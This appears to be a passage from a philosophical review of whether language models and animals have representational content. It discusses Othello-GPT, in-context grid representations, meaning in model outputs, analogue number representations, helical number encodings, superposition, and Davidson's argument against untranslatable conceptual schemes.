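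According to Millière and Buckner, further research suggests that Othello-GPT learned to work out the board using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate local rules that sometimes conflict but usually give the right answer when added together. One rule might cover only what happens to D4 when someone plays on C4, while an unrelated rule covers the same pattern elsewhere on the board. A person who learns Othello learns one rule about trapping discs and applies it everywhere.

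Whether this means that Othello-GPT lacks a "world model" depends on what the term requires. Millière and Buckner minimally define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of things in the system's surroundings and affects its behaviour. Othello-GPT appears to qualify, since even a messy collection of rules can produce a state for each square that the later layers use. It probably does not qualify if a world model must also be coherent, respecting the constraints of the game as a whole. A stronger definition requires planning, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that the network plays out possible sequences of moves in search of a win.

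### World models in recent language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality and use it to try out actions before taking them. A few years later, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. According to the survey, researchers still disagree about whether language models have anything similar. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that models that write one token at a time cannot have world models. Othello-GPT, which also writes one token at a time, seems to contradict this, unless LeCun is using one of the more demanding definitions.

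The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews findings that networks trained on text can have states corresponding to geographical coordinates and to positions in games. It also reviews findings that models lose track of changing situations and that changes in structure easily disrupt them.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested models on small grids of words that could not have appeared in their training data. The researchers placed common, unrelated words on the squares of a grid, so that "city" might be two squares from "wing". The models received only a long list of words, produced by moving repeatedly from one square to a random neighbour. As the list grew, the activations for neighbouring words generally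 became more alike, until distances between activations roughly matched distances on the grid. The ordinary meanings of the words could not explain this, because the researchers assigned words to squares at random.

The models then had to use the grid. They saw several pairs of words separated by the same step, such as two squares down, and had to complete a new pair. Four models with publicly available weights got only about 40% right on a grid of sixteen words. When the prompt gave every word's coordinates, some of them got more than 75% right, so learning the rule was not their main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert" because they are present in the activations but play no part in the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025 that write out their reasoning first, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.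 The researchers had no access to these models' activations and could judge them only by their answers.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found a way to get models to make more use of such representations. Their grids held the names of fruits, and before the real question they added worked examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places, so the examples' answers could not be reused for the question. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families.

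The worked examples led the models to use the grid more but not to learn it better, since a probe recovered it about equally well with and without them. Matsutani and colleagues erased the grid from the activations of several of the models and compared the damage with that from an equally large erasure elsewhere. The grid mattered more when the prompt contained examples. It had also moved within the activations, since probes trained on prompts with examples failed to find it in prompts without them. Perhaps the examples shift the information to a place where the later layers can use it. The examples also helped in other ways, such as by letting models eliminate some of the candidate answers. Even with examples, the models used the grid only in part.

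If representation requires use, a model may represent the grid when it reads one prompt but not when it reads a slightly shorter one, even though the same probing method finds the grid both times. The grids are also a problem for theories that base content on a history of selection, because a grid that exists only in one prompt cannot have shaped the weights. Harding leaves open whether learning within a prompt can give a state a function. A defender of these theories could say that training selected a general ability to track patterns in a text, and that the state for the grid gets its function from that ability. A camera similarly has the function of recording scenes that did not exist when it was made.

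### Whether the states are about the world or only about text

Whether a model trained on text can have states that represent Paris itself is a further question, because Paris, unlike a fruit grid, exists outside the page. The model is certainly causally connected to the city through the people who visited it and wrote about it. If the Seine ran somewhere else, they would have written different sentences, and the model would have different activations.

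However, a causal connection does not by itself establish a function. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin raised the worry that predicting the next token is the wrong sort of training to give a state the function of tracking the world. Pretraining does not penalise a false statement that is likely to appear in the text.

Mollo and Millière replied in 2025 that fine-tuning on people's preferences can supply the missing function, because it favours states that contribute to accurate answers. Millière and Buckner observe that, surprisingly, this makes cameras and bodies neither necessary nor sufficient for representation. A model that has only ever received text could represent Paris, and a robot might fail to represent the room it is in if nothing in its training depended on getting facts about rooms right.

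The people who judge the answers can reward only what they *believe* to be accurate, so perhaps the model's states have the function of tracking the judges' opinions. If most of the judges think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model will learn to say so. But a child also learns from a teacher who is sometimes mistaken, and few people would conclude that the child's thoughts are only about her teacher's opinions. When the judges are well informed, the facts about Australia explain most of their verdicts. The concern about opinions is stronger on subjects where the judges are often wrong or simply reward answers that please them.

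In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, the philosopher Quentin Ruyant instead treats a language model like a scientist's model of a pendulum, and asks what its makers have established it as a model *of*. They remove insults and low-quality text from the training data, then adjust the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of appropriate texts, most of them imaginary, and does not directly represent the world. But this claim is about the whole model as a tool. States inside the model could still represent other things, such as some of the physics described in the texts it learns to imitate.

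Harding deliberately avoids this dispute, and her tests would not settle it. If a researcher changes a state so that a model's answers place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the answers will change in the same way whether the state represents the tower or only what people write about it.

### Whether the printed words mean anything

A photocopier can print meaningful sentences even though nothing inside it represents what they are about. So whether a model's internal states have content is a separate question from whether the words it prints mean what they would mean if a person wrote them.

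Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's words mean nothing, because what a word means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and language models don't have the right intentions. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She means the animal, but the object in the window is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means that. Most of us would still say that Sita has said something false, so her intention determines what "bat" means. They extend this from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to determine which one she is using.

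If an ant happened to trace Sita's sentence in the sand, we could read it as a remark about an animal, but only by pretending that someone had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and think it is the only kind chatbots' answers have. They accept that people can still learn a great deal from those answers.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a word's history can largely determine what it refers to. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats it to her teacher. Her only belief about Peano is false, because Gödel proved it. Yet she has plainly said something about Peano, since she got the name from people who used it for him. Language models got it from such people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name takes an intention to use it as others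 do. The philosopher Saul Kripke, on whose work this approach draws, made the same point with the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. Others require less. As Millière and Buckner report, Koch thinks that a model's design can replace the intention, because it ensures that the model continues existing usage, and Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition is enough.

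Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers, whose output inherits the meaning of what went in. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond with a thought experiment in which a community writes exactly the same training text but means something quite different by it. The resulting model would be identical, so meaning apparently makes no difference to what it prints. But a photocopier would also print the same marks from that community's books, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are usually meaningful. Their stronger objection is that a model composes new texts, whereas a copier preserves one that somebody wrote. Models can even invent names, for example when they label the parts of a picture they have drawn with typed characters. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model may have the necessary intentions in such cases, if ascribing them is the best way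 to explain what it does.

Another defence appeals to inferential role. A model that draws the right inferences with "and" might thereby mean *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an AND gate, a simple electrical component, follows the same pattern with high and low voltages, and nobody thinks it means anything. The pattern amounts to *and* only if the things it combines already express propositions.

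The claim that models lack the right intentions is more open to experiment than Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the subject is animals or sport, but this is true only of the list the network starts with. Attention then adds information from the preceding words, so the activations for "bat" can differ after a sentence about caves and after one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also don't require intentions to be conscious. On their account, Sita intends to talk about an animal if her thought of the animal explains why she says "bat". Researchers could look for something similar with Harding's tests, by finding a state that distinguishes the two kinds of bat, changing it halfway through an answer, and checking whether the model then writes about the animal or the sport. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that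 a list of numbers can be interpreted in many ways. Answering them would require showing that the state is about bats in the first place, which depends on what training gave it the function of tracking.

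## Contents that are not shaped like sentences

Scientists have learned a great deal about animal minds, yet nobody seems able to find a sentence that expresses exactly what an animal thinks. The philosopher Jacob Beck raised this puzzle in *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013), and Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, introduces it with the example of a dog digging for a bone. If we say that the dog believes there is a bone under the ground, we credit it with our concept of a bone, though it presumably doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons. If we say that it believes there is food there, we leave out too much, since it would not dig like this for noodles.

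Beck considered four explanations for why researchers have been unable to state animals' thoughts in exact sentences. He concluded that the obstacle is format, because animals' thoughts are not put together the way sentences are. He doubted that researchers just need more time, since forty years of experiments had brought them no closer to exact sentences. He also rejected the explanation that animals can't talk. We can find out whether a person prefers pears to apples by repeatedly offering both, and similar experiments work on animals. The remaining explanation was that the contents are unfamiliar, as Aristotle's notion of *psyche* is to a modern reader. Beck replied that scholars do come to understand such notions, and that animals share many of their basic representations, such as those of objects and agents, with human infants.

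Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, compares putting animal thoughts into words to translating the Mona Lisa. "A woman smiling slyly" fits countless other smiles. A list of coloured pixels would be precise, but Beck calls it a set of instructions for reproducing the painting, not a translation. Similarly, instructions to press T, then H, then E could reproduce a newspaper's front page, but they would be about keys, not the news. Beck takes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine the idea that we translate sentences largely by translating their words. If a thought has no parts that match words, it has no exact translation. Beck doesn't mean that animals literally think in pictures.

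Danón objects that the painting does show a woman, so the word "woman" fits it even though it leaves out most of the detail. With animals, even vague words may not fit. When researchers played the recorded scream of a young vervet monkey, the other females looked at its mother. They evidently connected the young monkey with its mother, but "mother" and even "relative" involve ideas of birth and descent that the monkeys probably lack. If format were the only obstacle, some general word ought to work. Danón thinks missing concepts are a second obstacle, and adds that scholars have argued over how to translate *psyche* for much longer than forty years.

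Beck's premise about format is also disputed. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues have argued that complex reasoning in infants and animals requires sentence-like structures, and *Animal thought exceeds language-of-thought* (2023) replies that the reasoning can be complex without abstract concepts. Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, says the evidence for logical reasoning in infants and animals is weak. Infants under 17 months fail even the simplest tests of reasoning from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", and few animals have done well on similar tests.

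### Approximate number

The best-studied candidate for a thought without sentence-like parts is an analogue magnitude state. It represents one quantity with another quantity inside the system, as a thermometer represents temperature by the height of its mercury. Humans and many animals seem to have such states for number. Clarke and Beck's *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers* describes an experiment in which six-month-old babies grew bored with pictures of 8 dots. Their interest returned when they saw 16 dots, but not when they saw 12. By nine months, babies can tell apart numbers in the ratio 2 to 3. Adults perform similarly when dots flash by too quickly to count.

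What matters is the ratio between two numbers, not the difference. In a common model of the system, n items produce an internal magnitude that varies from one occasion to the next around an average of n, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of w × n. The probability of correctly picking the larger of two numbers is then

P(correct) = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. With w at 0.2, the system tells 5 from 10 about 99% of the time, and does exactly as well with 10 and 20. It gets 8 and 10 right 78% of the time but 10 and 12 only 74% of the time, although the numbers in each pair differ by two. It gets 38 and 40 right 57% of the time, little better than guessing.

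When a monkey looks at seven berries, it is misleading to say "The monkey thinks there are about seven berries." A person who thinks "about seven" has the exact number in mind and allows for some error, but the monkey may never have had a thought about exactly seven of anything. Clarke and Beck report that neurons in monkeys' brains that respond most to seven items often fire for six or eight, and occasionally for five or nine. "Between five and nine" would be no better, because it sets sharp boundaries where the monkey's state fades out gradually.

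Some critics conclude that such states don't represent number at all. The states might instead represent the area or density of the dots, or number-like substitutes that theorists call "numerosities". But newborn babies can match the number of tones they hear to the number of shapes they see, and tones have no area. Clarke and Beck hold that the system does represent numbers, but imprecisely. They compare it with taste, which plausibly represents the concentration of sodium chloride, but as saltiness rather than as a quantity of sodium and chlorine. They also argue that the system represents fractions such as 3.5. Ball replies that the evidence supports only ratios and positive whole numbers, and that *what* a system represents is not so independent of *how* it does so. If Clarke and Beck are right, an English sentence can name the number the monkey represents and still misstate how the monkey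 thinks of it.

Analogue magnitudes can also guide decisions about things that are out of sight. A long-tailed hummingbird may fly more than half a kilometre to a flower. If it returns too soon, the flower will not have refilled, and if it waits too long, a competitor may have drunk the nectar. Beck describes experiments with artificial flowers in which hummingbirds timed their visits well, as if they multiplied the rate at which each flower refilled by the time since it was last empty. Such a calculation could use only magnitudes and no sentences.

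### Concepts that recombine

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test for conceptual thought called the Generality Constraint. In Beck's formulation in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (2011), anyone who can think with concepts that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that the soup is cold and that the moon is round can also think that the moon is cold.

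Beck argues that analogue magnitude states fail this test. Suppose a pigeon can tell 38 pecks from 50, and 40 pecks from 60. If it had the concepts 38, 40 and LESS THAN, it could combine them to think that 38 is less than 40. It apparently can't, because the states for 38 and 40 overlap almost completely. A person might also be unable to see which of two crowds of dots is larger, but could still wonder whether 38 is less than 40.

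Gray (2014), in *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, replies that pigeons could have "numerical-ish" concepts that pass the test. On this account, 38ish is less than 50ish but not less than 40ish. A pigeon that treats 38 and 40 alike is therefore not failing to combine its concepts, because concepts of this kind don't distinguish the two. Gray's reply doesn't make the concepts easier to translate, since they are ordered differently from ordinary number words. 38ish is no less than 40ish, and 40ish may be no less than 43ish, but steps like these eventually lead to 50ish, and 38ish is less than 50ish.

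If the pigeon has no number concepts, its state has nonconceptual content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), a state has such content if it represents the world in a way that we can specify only with concepts its owner need not have. Many philosophers think human perception has nonconceptual content too. Most people can see that two paint chips are slightly different reds, but they have no separate concept for each shade. John McDowell answered that they can think of each one as "that shade". Critics doubt that this amounts to a concept, because people often can't recognise the exact shade again a moment later. The phrase "that shade" also doesn't tell someone who can't see the chip which shade it is.

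Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, find a gap in the argument from colour. Our judging both chips to be red shows that perception doesn't use the concept RED, but it might use finer concepts instead. They also stress that philosophers don't agree on what makes a state conceptual. This may not matter much for translation, because a state can be hard to put into words whether we call its parts very fine concepts or no concepts at all.

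### Maps

Some representations can be recombined even though they don't have the form of a sentence. A map has symbols for churches, fountains and roads, and a mapmaker can swap the church and the fountain to show a different town. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that an animal could think systematically, and combine old elements in new ways, by using something like a map. She has also suggested that monkeys use tree-like structures to keep track of who dominates whom, which would let them infer that A outranks C if A outranks B and B outranks C.

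A map still differs from a set of sentences, and translation between them goes wrong in both directions. Someone can say that there is a church in the village without saying where, but a mapmaker has to put the church somewhere, which fixes its distance and direction from everything else on the map. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske draws this contrast by saying that a representation carries the information that s is F in *digital* form if it carries nothing more about s than that fact and what follows from it, and in *analogue* form if it always carries more. A plain map is also bad at expressing general claims. It can show three churches, but it has no obvious way to show that every village has a church, or that one of two villages has a church and nobody knows which.

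This is also why reports in English can mislead. Danón observes that if we say one chimpanzee thinks another is his superior, we suggest that the first could also think the other is *not* his superior. We can add "not" to any English sentence, but the first chimpanzee's way of representing rank may have no equivalent.

People may use "format" to mean either how a content is structured, which shows in what the system can do with it, or how the vehicle is built (Beck 2023). The argument about the pigeon is based on its abilities and didn't require examining its brain. Researchers usually learn what a system can do before they can examine its vehicles, but with neural networks they can see the vehicles in full and then have to find out what the network does with them.

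### Circles and helices

A network can represent a feature simply, as a direction in its activations. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly it represents the feature. Some features don't suit a single direction. The days of the week repeat, so a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put two neighbouring days at opposite ends. In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review work on the shapes that networks use instead. In one of the studies they cover, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another.

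A circle makes it easy to calculate with days. If Monday is 0, Tuesday is 1, and so on up to 6 for Sunday, then day k sits at an angle of 360° × k/7, and moving forward one day is a turn of about 51.4°. Friday is at 205.7°, and moving forward four days adds another 205.7°. The total is 411.4°, which is 51.4° past a full turn, so the answer is Tuesday. Engels and colleagues gave models problems of this kind, such as what day comes two days after Monday. When they moved an activation to a different place on the circle, the answers changed accordingly, so the models were using the circle to calculate them.

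Seven short sentences, from "Tuesday follows Monday" to "Monday follows Sunday", can give the order of the days, but the circle also has points between the days. A point at 40° is past Monday and most of the way to Tuesday. If the model uses the gap for the time of day, "It is nearly Tuesday" might be a fair translation. If it uses the gap for uncertainty about which day it is, "It is probably Tuesday, but it may be Monday" would be better. The angle is the same in both cases, so to choose between the translations a researcher would need to know what kinds of text produce such points and what the later layers do with them.

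Numbers need something more elaborate, because they have a size as well as digits that repeat. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that several language models place numbers on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. Roughly, the activation for a number a contains

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with the last two repeated for several periods T, including 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first term grows with the number. The others go round in a circle every T steps, so the circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit. To add 27 and 15 on that circle, the model would combine seven tenths of a turn with five tenths, which makes one full turn and two tenths. The last digit is therefore 2, and a rough sense of size is enough to settle on 42 rather than 32 or 52. Other researchers have found a separate circle for each digit.

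Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked in language models for the kind of magnitude scale that animals seem to use. He gave Llama and Mistral models 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity", and measured the distances between the resulting activations. The distances depended on ratios, so 10 was about as far from 20 as 100 was from 200. At the layers where the pattern was clearest in Llama, ratios accounted for 83–88% of the variation in distance, and numerical differences for only 14–32%. Lengths and durations followed the same pattern. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the scale was curved or straight, and Cacioli points out that a gentle curve looks straight over a short range.

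But the models didn't always use this scale. When comparing numbers, Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell which was larger, which is within the human range, but Mistral showed no such threshold. Both models did no better than chance at comparing lengths or durations. In the early layers, shifting activations in the direction of greater size affected comparisons about four times as much as shifting them in random directions. In later layers, where the scale was clearest, it had barely more effect than a random shift. If a pattern counts as a representation only when the model uses it, the clearest scale in the network may not represent size at all. However, the shifts were in straight lines, so they could have missed a use that depends on the curve.

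Beck cites evidence that, in people, damage to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, can impair approximate but not exact arithmetic, and that damage to language areas at the front can do the opposite. A language model that has both a curved scale for size and circles for digits might likewise have two representations of the number 38, and "thirty-eight" would translate only one of them well.

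### Probabilities over hidden states

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small networks on a task for which they could calculate in advance what a network ought to represent. The task was to predict sequences of symbols from a source that passes through hidden states. A simple example of such a source has three states, A, B and C. In each state it prints the matching letter (a, b or c) with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.1. Someone who sees only the letters can never be sure of the state, but can work out how likely each state is.

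The best prediction depends on all three probabilities. They add up to 1, so every possible distribution corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Shai and colleagues found such a triangle in the networks' activations. A single linear formula turned the activations into the right points, which formed a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The networks had received only the symbols, with no information about the states.

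Shai and colleagues call each of these distributions a "belief state", a technical term from the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty. It means the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the sequence so far. Finding one in a network doesn't show that the network believes anything or has credences, and it leaves open whether the network can have attitudes to contents of this sort.

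Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the source's state, then sees it print "ab". Updating the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and allowing for a possible change of state after each letter, gives about 0.31 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.15 for C. If the source had printed "cb" instead, the figures for A and C would be swapped.

"The source is probably in state B" is true after both "ab" and "cb". It gives the most likely state but leaves out the relative probabilities of the other two, which affect what the observer should conclude next. If the next letter is "a", the probability that the source was in state A when it printed that letter is 0.78 after "ab", but only 0.59 after "cb". A longer sentence, such as "It is probably in B, and if not, more likely in A than C", gives the order of the probabilities but not their values. A network that replaced the distribution with either sentence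 would make worse predictions.

### More features than dimensions

Even when a network represents things that have ordinary names, its activations may not divide into parts that match them. A list of d numbers has room for only d perpendicular directions, so if each feature needed its own, a network could not represent more features than it had dimensions. As Pierucci and colleagues recount, Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in small networks that features can overlap instead, which allows many more of them to fit. Elhage's group calls this superposition.

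Suppose five features, V, W, X, Y and Z, share two dimensions, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, in that order. A later layer detects a feature by measuring how far the activation extends in its direction. If only V is active, with a strength of 1, the measurement is 1 for V, 0.31 for its neighbours W and Z, and −0.81 for X and Y. A layer that ignores anything below 0.5 will correctly detect only V. But if V and X are both active with a strength of 1, they add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly towards W. The layer will then miss V and X and detect W, which is inactive.

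Superposition works best when features are seldom active together. More dimensions also help. A space with thousands of them has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so most pairs of features barely interfere with each other.

A sentence has definite parts. "The tree shades the house" contains "the tree" and "shades the house", but "tree … house" is not one of its parts. In the pentagon, the activation alone doesn't determine whether it consists of a weak W or of V and X together. A researcher can only guess, based on which features tend to be active in similar texts. But this ambiguity is in the vehicle, the activation that carries the content. If V stands for Paris and X for rain, someone who has separated the two can state the content in plain English. The probabilities in the triangle are harder to put into everyday words, even for someone who has found them.

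### What mathematics can state

Still, "0.31 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.15 for C" gives the distribution to two decimal places, and anyone who wants more can calculate them. A mathematician could likewise give a point on the circle of weekdays as an angle, or a number's place on a helix as a formula. These contents are hard to express in short conversational sentences, but language can express them if it includes mathematics.

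The three probabilities describe the source of the letters, which is what the activation is about, just as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain describes the weather. Beck might object that offering them as a translation repeats the mistake of describing the Mona Lisa pixel by pixel. That objection would be fair if the translation were a list of the thousands of numbers in the activation. Such a list describes the vehicle, and someone could use it to reproduce the activation without knowing what it represents.

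The pigeon is a harder case because we can specify its state for 38 pecks with an average and a standard deviation, but the pigeon has neither concept. Danón borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between using our language to *express* a creature's thought and using it to *describe* the thought indirectly. The formula describes the pigeon's state very well. Whether it also gives the state's content depends on whether a report of a thought may use concepts the thinker lacks. Defenders of nonconceptual content say it may. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, for instance, specifies what a person sees by stating, for each point around her that she can tell apart from its neighbours, whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity and colour. Her perception is correct if the space around her is filled in one of the ways that fit this description.

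Some contents are hard to convey in sentences because a person can grasp only so much at once. Nobody could read out Peacocke's specification for a single glance at a kitchen, and no listener could picture the kitchen from it. A network's representations may pose the same difficulty. Three probabilities are easy to take in, but a person who read every probability in a distribution over ten thousand hidden states would still have little idea what the network was going to do, though a computer could make good use of the same figures.

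An exact statement also needs labels for its numbers. Shai and colleagues knew what A, B and C were because they had built the source. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind web text, and if a large model tracks some of them, there may be no existing word or concept to label the numbers with.

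## Whether a machine could have concepts that no human language expresses

A thought can be hard to translate even if it is structured like a sentence, because the translator's language may have no match for one of the thought's parts. Danón thought this was part of the difficulty in translating the thoughts of vervet monkeys, which probably lack the concept MOTHER. Animals' concepts are presumably simpler than ours in most cases, but a machine that has learned from more data than anyone could read might have concepts that people lack because nobody has needed or noticed them.

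Thomas Hofweber (2006), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, points out that no one can give an example in English of a property that English can't express, because anyone who said that the property of being F was inexpressible would have just expressed it. The case for inexpressible concepts therefore has to be indirect.

### Two imagined machines

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) describes a community where people have started dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system the area's medical records, weather data, court rulings, social media posts and GPS traces. The system finds a factor that seems to explain the deaths, and identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of it. If the factor is an undiscovered disease, the researchers only need to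 name it. But it may not fit any category people have, such as disease or violence, and then the researchers would hardly know what to look for.

People would at least know that the expression they lacked was a predicate, like "is infected", because the system divides things into those that have the factor and those that don't. They might learn to apply the predicate themselves by studying enough examples.

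The other machine draws maps, and it can change its own methods to represent its surroundings better. It adopts projections that people find less and less natural, then a geometry unlike the one they learn at school. It begins to combine relations of distance, time and politics, and what each symbol represents comes to depend on all the others. Eventually nobody can read its maps or even recognise them as maps. The researchers wouldn't know whether they were missing a predicate, because the maps may contain nothing that works like a predicate or a name.

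A machine's English output may not mean what the same words mean when a person uses them. Cappelen and Dever think that if a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", it takes further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. They suggest that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might use English sentences to express something with no truth conditions, such as a constraint on probabilities. This example may be less foreign to us than it sounds, since the English sentence "Rain is at least twice as likely as snow" also expresses a constraint on probabilities.

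The philosopher Matti Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, reserves "alien" for languages that differ from ours in structure, either because they build sentences out of something other than names, predicates and the like, or because they have no sentences with truth conditions. So he would not call the missing predicate alien. He compares such cases with "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are either green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed by then. The grouping is strange, but Goodman defined it in one sentence. The factor behind the deaths might be definable in the same way, but at much greater length.

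Eklund believes that such languages are possible. According to *Alien Structure*, a review of his 2024 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues simply that it would be a miracle if familiar languages included every possible one. That seems right, but it gives no reason to expect an alien language in any particular machine. Language models learn from human text, which should push them towards familiar structures. But Eklund notes that they learn with general mechanisms rather than a faculty specific to language. If human biology limits the structure of human languages, the same limit need not apply to the models.

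### Alien metasemantics

Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word mean what it does, as distinct from the study of what it means. Fodor's, Millikan's and Shea's theories of content are all metasemantic theories.

Cappelen and Dever think that how words get their meaning could differ between speakers. "Aristotle" refers to a particular man because a chain of speakers leads back to him. If people had always ignored that history and let each speaker's own description decide who the name referred to, names would work differently. A machine's words might get their meaning in a way that no human's do. GPT-3, for example, learned partly from web pages in the Common Crawl archive, so what it means by "snow is white" might depend on how the archive extracts and stores text. Even then, the sentence might still mean that snow is white. And a machine whose states got their content just as ours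 do might have concepts that we lack.

If anything at all could determine content, everything would have content. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex answers that these are requirements for humans, and that rocks say things by having quartz crystals in certain places.

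Their reply to Alex begins with an analogy to recessions. A society without banks or jobs can't have a recession that consists of high unemployment, but it could have one that consists of a fall in barter. It couldn't have one that consists of everybody needing a haircut. We know this because we know that a recession is a slowdown in economic growth. Similarly, if content is a matter of truth conditions, whatever fixes it has to separate situations where the content is true from those where it is false. A system that reacts differently to snow and to sunshine might do this, but the quartz doesn't, because it stays where it is whatever the weather.

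This reply doesn't work if a machine's contents have no truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever then consider what we use the notion of content for, such as explaining people's actions and judging whether they moved rationally from one thought to the next. They imagine an AI that helps guide the world economy and produces outputs that nobody understands. Someone proposes that the contents of these outputs are probability distributions over sets of game strategies, and that the AI's simulated games and the stock market's reactions determine those contents. The proposal is plausible if it helps us assess how well the AI guides the economy and prepares itself to spot opportunities, and nobody could make a similar case for the rock.

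Some machines may do nothing that resembles acting or weighing evidence. Cappelen and Dever would then ask why we care about action and evidence, and look for something in the machine that matters for the same reason. They accept that such questions could go on without end. Eklund doubts that meaning could depend on an endless chain of explanations, and would prefer a single theory of what fixes meaning in every possible language, with humans and machines as special cases. Shea's theory moves towards such a theory because it covers evolution, learning and design. If it is correct, a trained network's representations get their content in much the same way as an animal's do.

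### Whether an untranslatable language makes sense

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of concepts radically different from our own. He was responding to thinkers who held that distant cultures or earlier scientists had conceptual schemes that we can't translate into ours. He observed that they supported this claim by describing those schemes in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, held that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

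Davidson treated languages that people can translate into each other as sharing one conceptual scheme. A completely different scheme would be a language that we couldn't translate at all, and he asked what would make it a language. A common answer was that it would fit its speakers' experience. Davidson argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so this answer amounts to saying that the language's sentences are largely true but untranslatable.

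He thought that we have no grasp of truth that would let us make this claim. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed a test for any theory of truth for a language. The theory must yield, for every sentence of the language, a statement like this one:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence. For an untranslatable language, nobody could complete a single statement of this form.

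Davidson also argued from how we interpret speakers. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls are similar two-masted boats.) He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. An interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a language also has to work out beliefs and meanings together, and must begin by assuming that the speakers are right about most things. So we could never be in a position to conclude that their concepts were radically different from ours.

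Davidson did accept smaller failures of translation. One language may have a predicate with no match in another, and we can understand this because we can translate most of what surrounds it. The data-mining system's factor is therefore compatible with his argument, but the unreadable maps are not.

Cappelen and Dever reply first that an interpreter's methods may produce no translation. We might see that a machine was sorting objects intelligently but find that none of our categories matched its sorting. Davidson could agree if this happened with only a few categories. Their second, stronger reply is that his method works only on something that has beliefs and desires, acts rationally or knows things, and AI systems may do none of this. If so, the method's failure wouldn't show that a system's states lacked content. Davidson would probably answer that a system without beliefs has no language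 either, but even a thermostat seems to represent something.

His point about truth is harder to avoid. Researchers can erase a state from a network and see what happens without knowing what the state represents. But to use Harding's test for misrepresentation, they have to know what would have made the state correct, and they can't say that if no human language expresses its content. They might still have good evidence that the state was usually correct. If fewer people died whenever the community acted on the data-mining system's advice, that would be a reason to trust the system, even if nobody could say what it had found.

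The map-maker's gradual changes may not offer another way round Davidson. He considered a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He replied that our only evidence that the Saturnians were translating anything would be our own translation of Saturnian. The map-maker could provide better evidence by recording every change, so that people could check each one. But anyone who could follow all the changes could also reverse them and read the final map, unless a little was lost each time.

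### Degrees of inexpressibility

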